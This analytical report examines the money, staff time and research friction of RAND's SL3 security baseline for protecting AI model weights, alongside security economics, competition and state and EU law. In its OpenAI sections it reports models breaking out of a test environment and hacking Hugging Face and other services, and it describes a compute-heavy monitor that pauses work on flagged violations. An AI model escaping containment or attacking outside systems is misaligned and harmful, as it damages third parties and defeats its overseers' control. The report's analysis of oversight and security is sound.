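A lab can shorten the waits by having more people available to review requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) put the share of employees in security and related jobs at 5.2 percent, down from about 8 percent a year earlier, though the number of people may still have risen because the company was growing quickly. That share is near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that Anthropic expected in its own security standard, and a team of that size probably has little time for urgent reviews unless colleagues or software handle the routine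 ones.

Waiting for approvals may also leave expensive computers idle. At an assumed $6 billion a year, the 2,000-person lab spends about $685,000 an hour on compute. If an experiment reserves a tenth of the machines and they sit idle for an hour awaiting approval, the lab wastes $68,500. If half of all compute goes to research and approvals leave 1 percent of that half idle, the yearly cost is $30 million, almost twice the cost of the 15 minutes.

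Good scheduling can prevent much of the waste from machines sitting idle while an experiment awaits approval. The lab can require approval before the experiment reserves machines, so that other jobs can use them in the meantime. This works less well when a large training run stops unexpectedly and needs a sensitive change before it can restart. The lab should have reviewers on call for those cases.

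### When AI agents make most of the requests

AI agents can make far more requests than the people who supervise them. If each researcher's agents made 40 requests a day and a person spent one minute reviewing each, the reviews would take 40 minutes per researcher, or about 8 percent of an eight-hour day, not counting the researcher's own requests. Reviewers who see 40 similar requests are also likely to start approving them without reading them.

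Delays also matter more when agents speed up the work. A 30-minute delay adds 6 percent to a task that takes a person eight hours, but 50 percent if an agent can do the same task in one hour.

One solution is to approve a whole task instead of each step. A researcher could request permission for an agent to use one model and one dataset until six o'clock, with a small output quota. The software would allow anything within those limits and refer everything else to a person. Permissions that expire suit agents because an agent doesn't need access after its task ends. A person should still approve any copying of the weights and any change to the controls.

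An output limit set above human reading speed may not slow a person down, but it can slow an agent, which reads much faster. It would be better to run the agent inside the restricted environment, where it can examine large amounts of data and send out a short report. The lab then has to treat the agent as an insider with access to the weights and monitor it accordingly.

That monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring its models during training and testing needs about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. If the 2,000-person lab applied this to a tenth of its $6 billion compute budget, it would cost $120 million a year, more than the rest of the baseline. OpenAI designed the system mainly to stop its own models from attacking other systems, so a lab that only wants to prevent theft may need much less.

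Monitoring can stop work too. When OpenAI's system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Frequent false alarms would therefore take up researchers' time as well as compute.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Replacing an old security control can sometimes give a lab both stronger protection and faster logins. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016) studied a two-year deployment of hardware keys at Google, where they worked. People spent nearly two-thirds less time logging in with the keys than with one-time codes they had to type in. About 3 percent of attempts with codes failed, and none did with the keys. Because the study compared keys with another security measure, it doesn't show that a key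 is faster than no extra check.

The number of logins matters as well as the speed of each one. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (2014), Sasse, Steves and colleagues asked 23 employees of a US government organization to keep a diary of their logins for 24 hours, then interviewed them. The employees found the interruptions a bigger problem than the seconds spent typing. They rearranged tasks to avoid logging in, and some stopped using devices or services that asked too often. SL3 labs should expect similar behaviour if researchers have to prove their identity every few minutes.

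For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security rules. They concluded that people weigh the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and the company, and have a limited "budget" for inconvenience. Once the rules have used it up, people look for ways around them. The sample was small and the budget is a metaphor, so the study can't be used to calculate how many minutes a researcher will tolerate. But it suggests that a lab should remove controls that do little before adding demanding ones.

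A burdensome control can weaken security as well as slow research. If getting results out of a restricted environment takes a day, a researcher may be tempted to run the next experiment outside it or ask a colleague with more access to pass on the data.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary people were often right to ignore security advice, because following it took more time than it saved. He valued their time at twice the US minimum wage and calculated that if every American internet user spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, the time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from phishing.

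An AI lab could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, whereas most of the people Herley considered would never have lost money to phishing. His method is still useful because it counts employees' time as a cost. A lab that adds five minutes a day to the work of 500 researchers should be able to say what it gets for the $5 million that time costs.

### What Anthropic's staff had to change

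Anthropic expected in 2024 that its ASL-3 Security Standard would require changing "every aspect" of employees' daily work. Its security team spent a lot of time with researchers and other staff, looking for ways to apply the controls without reducing productivity. The company said employees accepted multiparty authorization readily because engineers, researchers and even communications and finance staff already reviewed each other's work. Multiparty authorization would probably be harder to introduce at a lab where people are used to working alone.

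By May 2025, anyone at Anthropic who needed access to the weights had to log in with a hardware key, give a reason and get real-time approval from a second person. The permission expired automatically. Company devices ran only approved programs, and some code changes needed extra reviews. To save time, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, particularly small updates to code that people had already approved.

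Anthropic said that its new rules for code changes improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It gave no measurements, and it had an interest in showing that its policy was workable. The claim also covered only code changes, not all of the more than 100 new controls.

The output limits were still at an early stage. Anthropic expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, so researchers had probably not yet felt their full effect. The company also still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls. Exceptions keep work moving, but they make it hard to judge how much the complete system would hinder researchers.

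Setting the limits had an unexpected benefit, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, this also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Knowing how data flows may also save engineers time when they investigate a fault, though Anthropic didn't measure that.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened restrictions on internal information in 2025, according to unnamed people close to the company cited in a Financial Times report. SiliconANGLE summarized the report in *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a system called "tenting", only approved team members could see or discuss a project. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems.

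The new rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. OpenAI later adjusted the system so that people could learn about the projects they needed without gaining access to other projects.

Besides the weights, these restrictions covered ideas, code and conversations, which researchers share far more often than they open a file of weights. OpenAI's experience is therefore better evidence about the burden of keeping research secret than about the burden of SL3.

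The restrictions also seem to have left large gaps. The Reuters report *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, which makes it easy for engineers to reuse each other's work and for a thief's AI agent to search the code. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one didn't contain the weights.

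In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. That left those engineers less time for products or research systems. A lab that puts off security controls may have to divert staff like this, on top of the money it spends.

The month before, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 18 its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

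OpenAI's two-week pause was slightly longer than the delay from losing 15 minutes a day for a year, although it affected only some of the company's work. The comparison with the baseline isn't exact, because OpenAI was trying to contain its own models as well as prevent theft. But some changes were similar, including isolated networks and fewer permanent permissions.

Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that OpenAI also used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A fair estimate of how much security controls slow research should compare the time they take with the time that breaches and emergency repairs would have taken without them.

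### How much burden to expect at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that the two lowest levels of protection for research ideas impose little burden. At the third level, a lab would divide sensitive projects into formal compartments, ban personal devices for AI research, and restrict copying and screenshots. They expected staff to notice these constraints but thought them no stricter than those security-conscious defence contractors already accept.

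The two highest levels would change how a lab operates. The fourth includes isolated networks, limits on international travel and remote work only from approved places. At the fifth, researchers might have to live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The compartment rule would be particularly difficult in AI research, where people often combine ideas from different projects.

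Protecting weights should interfere less with daily work than protecting ideas to the same level, because the lab can keep the weights on a few servers, while ideas are in people's heads, messages and documents. The burden of SL3 for weights is therefore likely to be between minimal and noticeable for most staff, and heavier for the minority who work with the models' internals.

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued mostly about whether the benefits of strong security justified the costs. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. The team concluded that the answer depends on how valuable a lab's ideas are.

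The evidence came from a two-day workshop in May 2025, written worksheets and eight interviews. Half of the 20 workshop participants took part remotely in their own time. Most of the 20 were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was well placed to judge attacks and defences, but less able to judge how much a lost hour or an abandoned experiment sets a researcher back.

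A lab can get better evidence from its own systems. Before introducing the controls, it could start recording how long approvals take, how often permissions expire during an experiment and how many people ask for exceptions. It could also introduce the controls in one research group at a time and compare that group with the others. Surveys would help find experiments that people never proposed because getting access seemed like too much trouble.

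## Why a lab may choose to spend less than the baseline costs

A lab that counts only its own losses may have good financial reasons to spend less on security than the baseline costs. In a standard economic model, a 10 percent yearly chance of a theft that would cost the lab $2 billion justifies spending at most about $74 million a year. The baseline would cost a lab with 2,000 employees about $79 million. If the theft would cost everyone affected a total of $20 billion, the maximum rises to about $740 million. The 10 percent chance and both losses are illustrative assumptions.

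### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Their model starts with three numbers:

- the **threat probability**, *t*, is the chance that someone attacks;
- the **vulnerability**, *v*, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security;
- the **loss**, *λ*, is what a successful attack costs the company, including future profits.

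The chance of a breach is *t × v*, and the expected loss is *t × v × λ*. Suppose a lab has a 50 percent chance of facing a serious theft attempt in a year (*t*), and the attempt has a 20 percent chance of success (*v*). The yearly chance of a theft is then 10 percent. If a theft costs the lab $2 billion (*λ*), the expected loss is $200 million a year.

The breach function, *S(z, v)*, gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z* on extra security. Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability unchanged, and that each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Enough money can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as the company likes, but never all the way. The company's gain from spending *z* is:

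*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z*

The company should keep spending as long as an extra dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

### Where the 37 percent comes from

The best amount to spend depends on the shape of the breach function. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions. In one of them, *S = v^(αz+1)*, every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so the expected loss shrinks exponentially. If *E* is the expected loss before any extra spending and *k* measures how well the money works, the company wants to minimize:

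*total cost = z + E × e^(−kz)*

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss, which happens at *z = ln(kE) / k*. As a share of the expected loss, that is *ln(kE) / (kE)*. The expression *ln(x) / x* reaches its maximum of 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent, when *x* equals *e* (about 2.718). The best amount to spend is therefore never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss.

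The other family is *S = v / (αz+1)^β*, where *α* and *β* measure how effective the spending is. The highest possible share is *(β/(β+1))^(β+1)*, which is 25 percent when *β* is 1 and 30 percent when *β* is 2, and approaches 37 percent as *β* grows.

The 37 percent is an upper limit, and the best amount to spend is often well below it. The next table uses the exponential function and an expected loss of $200 million to show how the best amount changes with the price of halving the chance of theft.

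| Cost of halving the chance of theft | Best yearly spending | Yearly chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $38 million | 0.7% |
| $25 million | $62 million | 1.8% |
| $51 million | $74 million | 3.7% |
| $100 million | $47 million | 7.2% |
| $150 million | Nothing | 10% |

A lab doesn't need to spend much when security is cheap, and does better to accept more of the risk when it is expensive. Gordon and Loeb found that a company could even be right to leave its most vulnerable information unprotected if a modest budget would hardly make it safer. In one of their examples, extra security was worth buying only when vulnerability was between about 10 and 70 percent.

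### What the ceiling means for the 2,000-person lab

The $74 million ceiling is $5 million below the estimated cost of the baseline, but that difference is too small to show whether the baseline is worth funding, because its cost could be anywhere from about $50 million to $200 million. A slightly higher chance of theft would also raise the ceiling to $79 million. Under the 37 percent rule, that would take an expected loss of about $215 million a year, or a 10.7 percent chance of losing $2 billion.

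Lost research time makes the baseline harder to justify. If 500 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to security measures, that adds $16 million a year and brings the total to $95 million. Justifying that total would require an expected loss of at least $258 million.

However, Gordon and Loeb's *z* covers only spending beyond a company's existing security. A lab with good SL2 security already pays for part of the baseline. If that part cost $30 million, the remaining $49 million would be below the ceiling, provided the lab's chance of theft was still 10 percent with those defences in place.

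The ceiling also assumes that a lab can buy security a little at a time and stop at any point, but much of SL3 doesn't work that way. A restricted interface achieves little while old copies of the weights remain on other servers. If the lab has to choose between the whole package and nothing, it can compare the package's cost with the expected loss it prevents. A $79 million baseline costs less than that loss if it reduces the yearly chance of a $2 billion theft by four percentage points, for example from 10 to 6 percent.

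### When the ceiling doesn't hold

Gordon and Loeb proved their result only for their two families of functions and left open whether it held for all functions that met their assumptions, which it doesn't. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credited Hausken with the first counterexamples but noted that Hausken had dropped several of the original assumptions. Willemson then showed that the best amount to spend could approach 50 percent of the expected loss even when all of them hold.

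Willemson's function describes a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum, *b*:

*S = v × (1 − z/b)^k, up to z = b*

Suppose the expected loss is $200 million, removing the threat completely would also cost $200 million, and *k* is 2. The best amount to spend is then $100 million, which would more than cover the baseline. If *k* is close to 1, each dollar reduces the risk almost as much as the one before it until the threat is gone, and the best amount approaches the whole expected loss. That result requires relaxing a smoothness condition on the function that Willemson thought the model didn't need. Willemson also explained how to adjust the 50 percent example so that the risk never reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb had required.

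The ceiling holds if no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. It can fail if the last few dollars remove a larger percentage, which is plausible for a lab closing the last ways to copy its weights. Nobody can say which case fits a real lab without data on how often thieves succeed against different defences.

Several other assumptions also matter for an AI lab:

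- **Fixed costs.** Gordon and Loeb assumed there were none. Any fixed cost raises the ceiling by the same amount, unless it is so large that the company should buy nothing. Treating the $5.5 million for monitoring, red teams, audits and the insider programme as fixed would raise the lab's ceiling to $79 million, the same as the estimated cost.
- **Attitude to risk.** In the model, a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. A lab that might not survive the theft should be willing to pay more.
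- **The attacker's choices.** The threat probability is fixed, but real criminals can choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, and found that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.
- **The size of the loss.** Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets. The $74 million figure is therefore on firmer ground than the $740 million one.

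### Harm to people outside the lab

A thief who uses a stolen model for fraud or hacking mostly harms people unconnected to the lab. A lab that considers only its own finances will ignore these people's losses, which economists call externalities. In the example, the lab bears $2 billion of a $20 billion loss and has no financial reason to prevent the other $18 billion.

One ceiling is ten times the other, but the lab should increase its spending by less than tenfold because security spending has diminishing returns. The table uses the same exponential function that put the lab exactly at its ceiling and changes only the size of the loss.

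| | Counting the lab's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 37 percent ceiling | $74 million | $740 million |
| Best spending with the same breach function | $74 million | $243 million |
| Yearly chance of theft that remains | 3.7% | 0.37% |

If the lab counted everyone's losses from a theft, it would be worth spending another $170 million a year to cut the chance of theft by nine-tenths. The $79 million baseline would then pay for itself if it reduced that chance by only 0.4 percentage points.

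The loss to people outside the lab is the least certain estimate here. It depends on what the model can do, who steals it and how much better it is than free models. If it is hardly better, the argument from externalities is much weaker.

### The cost of slowing down alone

Competition gives labs another reason to spend less on security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs racing to build better models may see security as an expensive constraint. A lab may be even less willing to pay for it if it believes its rivals aren't doing so.

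Suppose two similar labs are each considering the baseline, which would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion theft from 10 to 4 percent. Adopting it would save each lab $120 million a year in expected losses and cost $95 million, including friction, for a net gain of $25 million. Suppose also that a lab adopting it alone would release models slightly later and lose $100 million in profit to the other. The table shows the yearly result for the first lab.

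| | Rival adopts the baseline | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts the baseline | +$25 million | −$75 million |
| Lab doesn't | +$100 million | $0 |

The lab makes more money by not adopting the baseline, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither adopts it, although both would be $25 million better off if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

It arises only if the lab that moves alone loses more than $25 million in profit. That isn't much for a leading lab. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $25 million equaled just over three hours of its revenue, though the profit on those sales would be far smaller.

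Security may not reduce sales. Losing 15 minutes a day would delay a lab by 11 days over a year, and few customers would change suppliers over that. A lab in a race also has a strong reason to protect its lead, because a theft could give a rival months of work. Competition probably discourages the controls that slow researchers most, such as tight output limits, much more than it discourages hardware keys or guards.

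### Whether customers and investors make up the difference

Mitch and colleagues described one argument against government intervention, that the market already punishes labs for poor security. Labs want to protect their intellectual property and reputation, several have published security commitments, and many can afford to keep them.

A theft could cost a large lab more than $2 billion. If a listed company worth $500 billion lost 1 percent of its value after a theft, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. A 10 percent yearly chance of that loss would raise the ceiling to $184 million, more than twice the estimated cost of the baseline. Managers who own shares would lose money too. The 2023 US disclosure rules also require listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it important to investors, which makes a known theft harder to hide.

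But investors can't react to a theft that nobody notices. They also can't easily tell SL2 from SL3 before a theft, so they may do little to reward a lab that pays for the better protection.

Customers have less reason to care about stolen weights than about stolen data. Their own service keeps working, and companies are unlikely to buy a model they know is stolen. The theft also matters less to the lab once it has released a better model, but people defrauded with the stolen one before then don't get their money back. Market pressure can give a large lab enough reason to pay for the baseline, but it doesn't make the lab account for most of the harm to others.

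### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that cover the security of model weights. Most of the duties in these laws apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A young lab with an expensive model and little revenue is exempt from those duties.

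California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

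A developer has to report a theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or certain other catastrophic harm, and then usually within 15 days. Criminals could therefore steal a lab's best model without the lab having to report it under this law. The law also excludes a fall in share price from its definition of property damage.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its security clause is almost the same as California's, but companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

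An earlier version of the New York law was stricter. It treated unauthorized disclosure of a model's weights as a reportable safety incident if the disclosure raised the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists its penalties as $10 million and $30 million. The current law may still become more demanding, because New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules under it and has long regulated cybersecurity. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

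Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check each year, starting in 2028, whether they comply. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the penalties, which match New York's.

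The audits will make broken promises easier to find. But the law firm Akerman notes that they test whether a developer follows its own protocols. A lab that promises SL3 and falls slightly short could therefore fail an audit it might have passed by promising only SL2. All three laws give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the lab to promise less.

The European Union is more specific. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity, and the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to the aim of SL3. The code's measures include encrypting the weights, restricting who can reach them, limiting output and paying for outside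 reviews. Signatories also promise to report a serious security breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter, could be fined up to about $2 billion.

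In the Gordon–Loeb model, a $1 million state penalty for every theft would raise the lab's spending ceiling by only about $37,000. A $2 billion fine would double the loss and raise the ceiling from $74 million to $147 million. The $147 million is an upper limit, because a well-defended lab might not have broken the law and the Commission could impose a much smaller fine. State penalties could still matter through bad publicity, but $1 million is less than the baseline costs in five days.

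### How other industries came to have security rules

Mitch and colleagues, all at RAND, looked at how the United States has made other industries take security seriously. They compared existing sets of rules, reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. The study's text counts seven sets of rules, while its overview lists eight:

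| Industry | What the rules protect | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | High-risk plants, from theft and sabotage | Government, until the law expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear power | Reactors | Government |
| Electricity | The grid | Industry and government |
| Payment cards | Card data | Industry |
| Health care | Patients' records | Government |
| Contractors with secret information | Classified information | Government |
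| Defence suppliers | Sensitive defence information | Government |
| Cloud providers | Government data | Government |

The team found that the bodies behind these rules thought market forces were too weak to make companies protect themselves adequately. In electricity and payment cards, one careless company could harm all the others. At chemical plants and reactors, a security failure could harm the public more than the owner. The rules for government contractors fit the finding less well, since they were mainly meant to protect government information shared with companies.

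Stolen weights most resemble the chemical and nuclear cases, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the lab. But Mitch and colleagues pointed out that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company seriously harming society, so the case for strict rules depends on how dangerous policymakers expect models to become.

Voluntary rules can fall short, as they did for the electricity grid. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without power, the industry set up a body to write voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and the body couldn't force them to. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

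Mandatory rules also failed when nobody checked whether companies followed them. US health officials at first relied mainly on companies' assessments of their own security. When the officials began auditing a sample of companies, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. But the government's team of investigators shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while breaches and complaints rose. Payment-card companies used automated scans, but some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

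These cases support Illinois's decision to require audits, but they don't show that regulation would give AI labs good security. The team chose only industries that already had rules, so it could not compare them with industries where market pressure had been enough. It also found too little public data to say which rules produced the best security, and it interviewed few current employees of AI labs.

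A common standard could still solve the problem of the two competing labs. If both had to adopt the baseline, neither would lose sales to the other, and each would gain $25 million a year. The standard would have to be specific enough for an auditor to test, and the penalty would have to exceed what a lab could gain by ignoring it. Mitch and colleagues urged caution partly because a standard would not remove competition from labs in countries without similar rules, such as China. They also warned that strict standards could keep small companies out of the market. That concern applies here because the baseline costs a 200-person lab about three times as much per employee as a 2,000-person one.

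## Whether money, staff, friction or management priority holds labs back

The largest AI labs fall short of the SL3 baseline even though they could probably afford to meet it. Low management priority explains their gaps in ordinary security better than cost or friction does, because many of the missing controls are cheap and researchers would hardly notice them. Protecting the weights from the people who work with them is harder, and friction and lack of time matter more there. A shortage of money or staff is more likely to hold back a small lab. These are inferences from public cases, because labs don't publish their security budgets, unfilled posts or test results.

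### What makes a constraint binding

A constraint is binding if relaxing it alone would bring the lab to the SL3 baseline. Money is the binding constraint if the lab would reach SL3 once its security chief had an unlimited budget, with the job market, the researchers' patience and the chief executive's priorities unchanged.

Nobody can run that experiment on a real lab, but each candidate leads to different predictions:

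| Candidate | What we should see if it binds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Richer labs are clearly more secure | Rich labs lack controls that cost little |
| Staff | Funded security posts stay empty | The lab has enough security staff and still falls short |
| Friction | Managers approve controls, then delay them or grant exceptions | Controls that nobody would notice are missing too |
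| Priority | Cheap and painless controls are missing | The lab lacks only expensive or disruptive controls |

Two problems can also hold a lab back at once. Suppose a lab has 60 of the 100 security staff it needs, and its researchers refuse to work under output limits. To reach SL3, it would have to both hire 40 more people and persuade the researchers to accept the limits.

Low management priority is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because a determined chief executive can ease the other three constraints by moving money, raising salaries, reassigning engineers or accepting slower research. Every shortfall can therefore be blamed on a lack of will, and no evidence could prove that explanation wrong. It is fairer to look only at controls that require almost no money, staff time or research time. Even then, one missing control may be a simple mistake, so a pattern of gaps is better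 evidence of low priority.

### What commentators have argued

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that labs lacked the will to improve security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that the leading labs treated security "as an afterthought", and that most rejected even basic measures if they cost anything or required any priority. He thought labs could easily match the security of secretive hedge funds. Some trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the company's advantage in an hour's conversation.

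Aschenbrenner also cited Google DeepMind's safety framework, which had a security scale from 0 to 4. He estimated a lab needed about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced criminals. He noted that DeepMind put itself at 0, though he thought it might still have the best security of any lab.

His essay describes the labs of 2024, relies partly on rumours, and focuses more on Chinese spies than on criminals. He also recognized that a lab might have a commercial reason to hold back on security, because a 10 percent slowdown could hurt it against its competitors even if the country would be better off with every lab accepting that slowdown.

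RAND was more measured that year, judging that labs could put most of its urgent measures in place within about a year if they made them a priority. These measures included keeping the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside red teams. RAND's judgment suggests that most of the necessary technology and skills already existed. But it was an expert forecast, and the urgent list was shorter than the full set of SL3 controls.

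Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, put more weight on friction. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argued that security is a burden mainly because it slows a company down, and that even fairly standard requirements, such as using a company phone, annoy staff. Because no lab was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, he wrote, a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival would be "simply untenable". Most measures do far less harm than that, but introducing them all at once would be disruptive, so labs tighten their security gradually.

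Brundage still thought the weights were worth protecting, even from states. The files are large, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even among the labs' own researchers. Governments and companies could also share the cost of developing better tools, such as chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs and open-source designs for secure interfaces. If he is right, labs could reduce some of the friction through better engineering, without changing their priorities.

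Other critics doubt that the labs even plan to be secure enough. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the option to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) also criticizes labs for giving few details about how they would protect their riskier models. Plans like these make it hard to tell whether a lab below SL3 tried to reach it and failed or never intended to.

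People who do security work often stress time and hiring as constraints. Google's long move to BeyondCorp supports this view, as does the former Secret Service agent's account of unfilled insider-risk jobs. On this view, a lab whose management wants better security and has the money for it can still have to wait.

### How Anthropic reached ASL-3

Anthropic is the best-documented example of what a lab can do after making a public commitment. In September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said those safeguards were achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning".

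Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would have to find a temporary measure that protected the weights equally well, such as moving them to an isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train equally capable models until the security was ready. Missing the standard could therefore interrupt the company's main work, which gave management an unusually strong reason to care about security.

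Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months after its first commitment. The timing depended on the model as well as the security team. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low.

Karnofsky thought the commitment had pushed the company to build up its security capacity faster, pay more attention to protecting the weights and work much harder on output limits. He believed that such commitments worked mainly by showing everyone in the company that its leaders supported a goal, so that anyone who got in the way would meet resistance. His account is good evidence that management priority matters, although he helped run the policy and gave no measurements.

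He also thought that concentrating on the weights may have led Anthropic to neglect what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack.

### Which insiders the standard covers

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the group of insiders its standard was meant to stop. Anthropic drew a new line between "basic" and "sophisticated" insider risk, based on access instead of skill:

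| | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders outside the standard | Highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights |
| A researcher with such access whom a criminal gang bribes | Probably covered | Not covered |
| An office employee without such access | Covered | Covered |

Critics suspect that Anthropic made the change because it would soon have to meet the standard and couldn't do so under the old wording. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic may also have simply been trying to clarify an ambiguous goal. Karnofsky wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should prevent even a technically skilled employee with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, which he considered unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had a lower standard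 in mind, which he thought Anthropic would probably meet even without output limits.

Anthropic was short of time only if it couldn't realistically have delayed its models. If it could have, it chose not to take the extra time, so it was short of will instead. Karnofsky didn't think a delay would have been wise while competitors kept going.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic complies

Critics also question whether Anthropic meets the narrower standard, which is supposed to stop corporate spies. The company depends on data centres run by large technology companies, some of which build competing models. In an online debate, one critic argued that executives and technicians at these companies could physically reach the machines that process Anthropic's weights. The critic thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights.

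An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against people at its partners with physical access to the machines but no authorization to access the weights, though they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that its own staff can't access customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim.

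Part of the disagreement is about wording. The Anthropic employee understood the exclusion to cover people with authorized access to the weights, but the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include many more people. The critic estimated that the broader reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

An outside test in which attackers had physical access to a partner's servers would help settle the technical question more than further argument about the wording. But even if Anthropic fully meets its own standard, it could fall short of the baseline, because RAND's SL3 covers senior researchers with access to sensitive systems.

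### What the 2026 policy leaves to the industry

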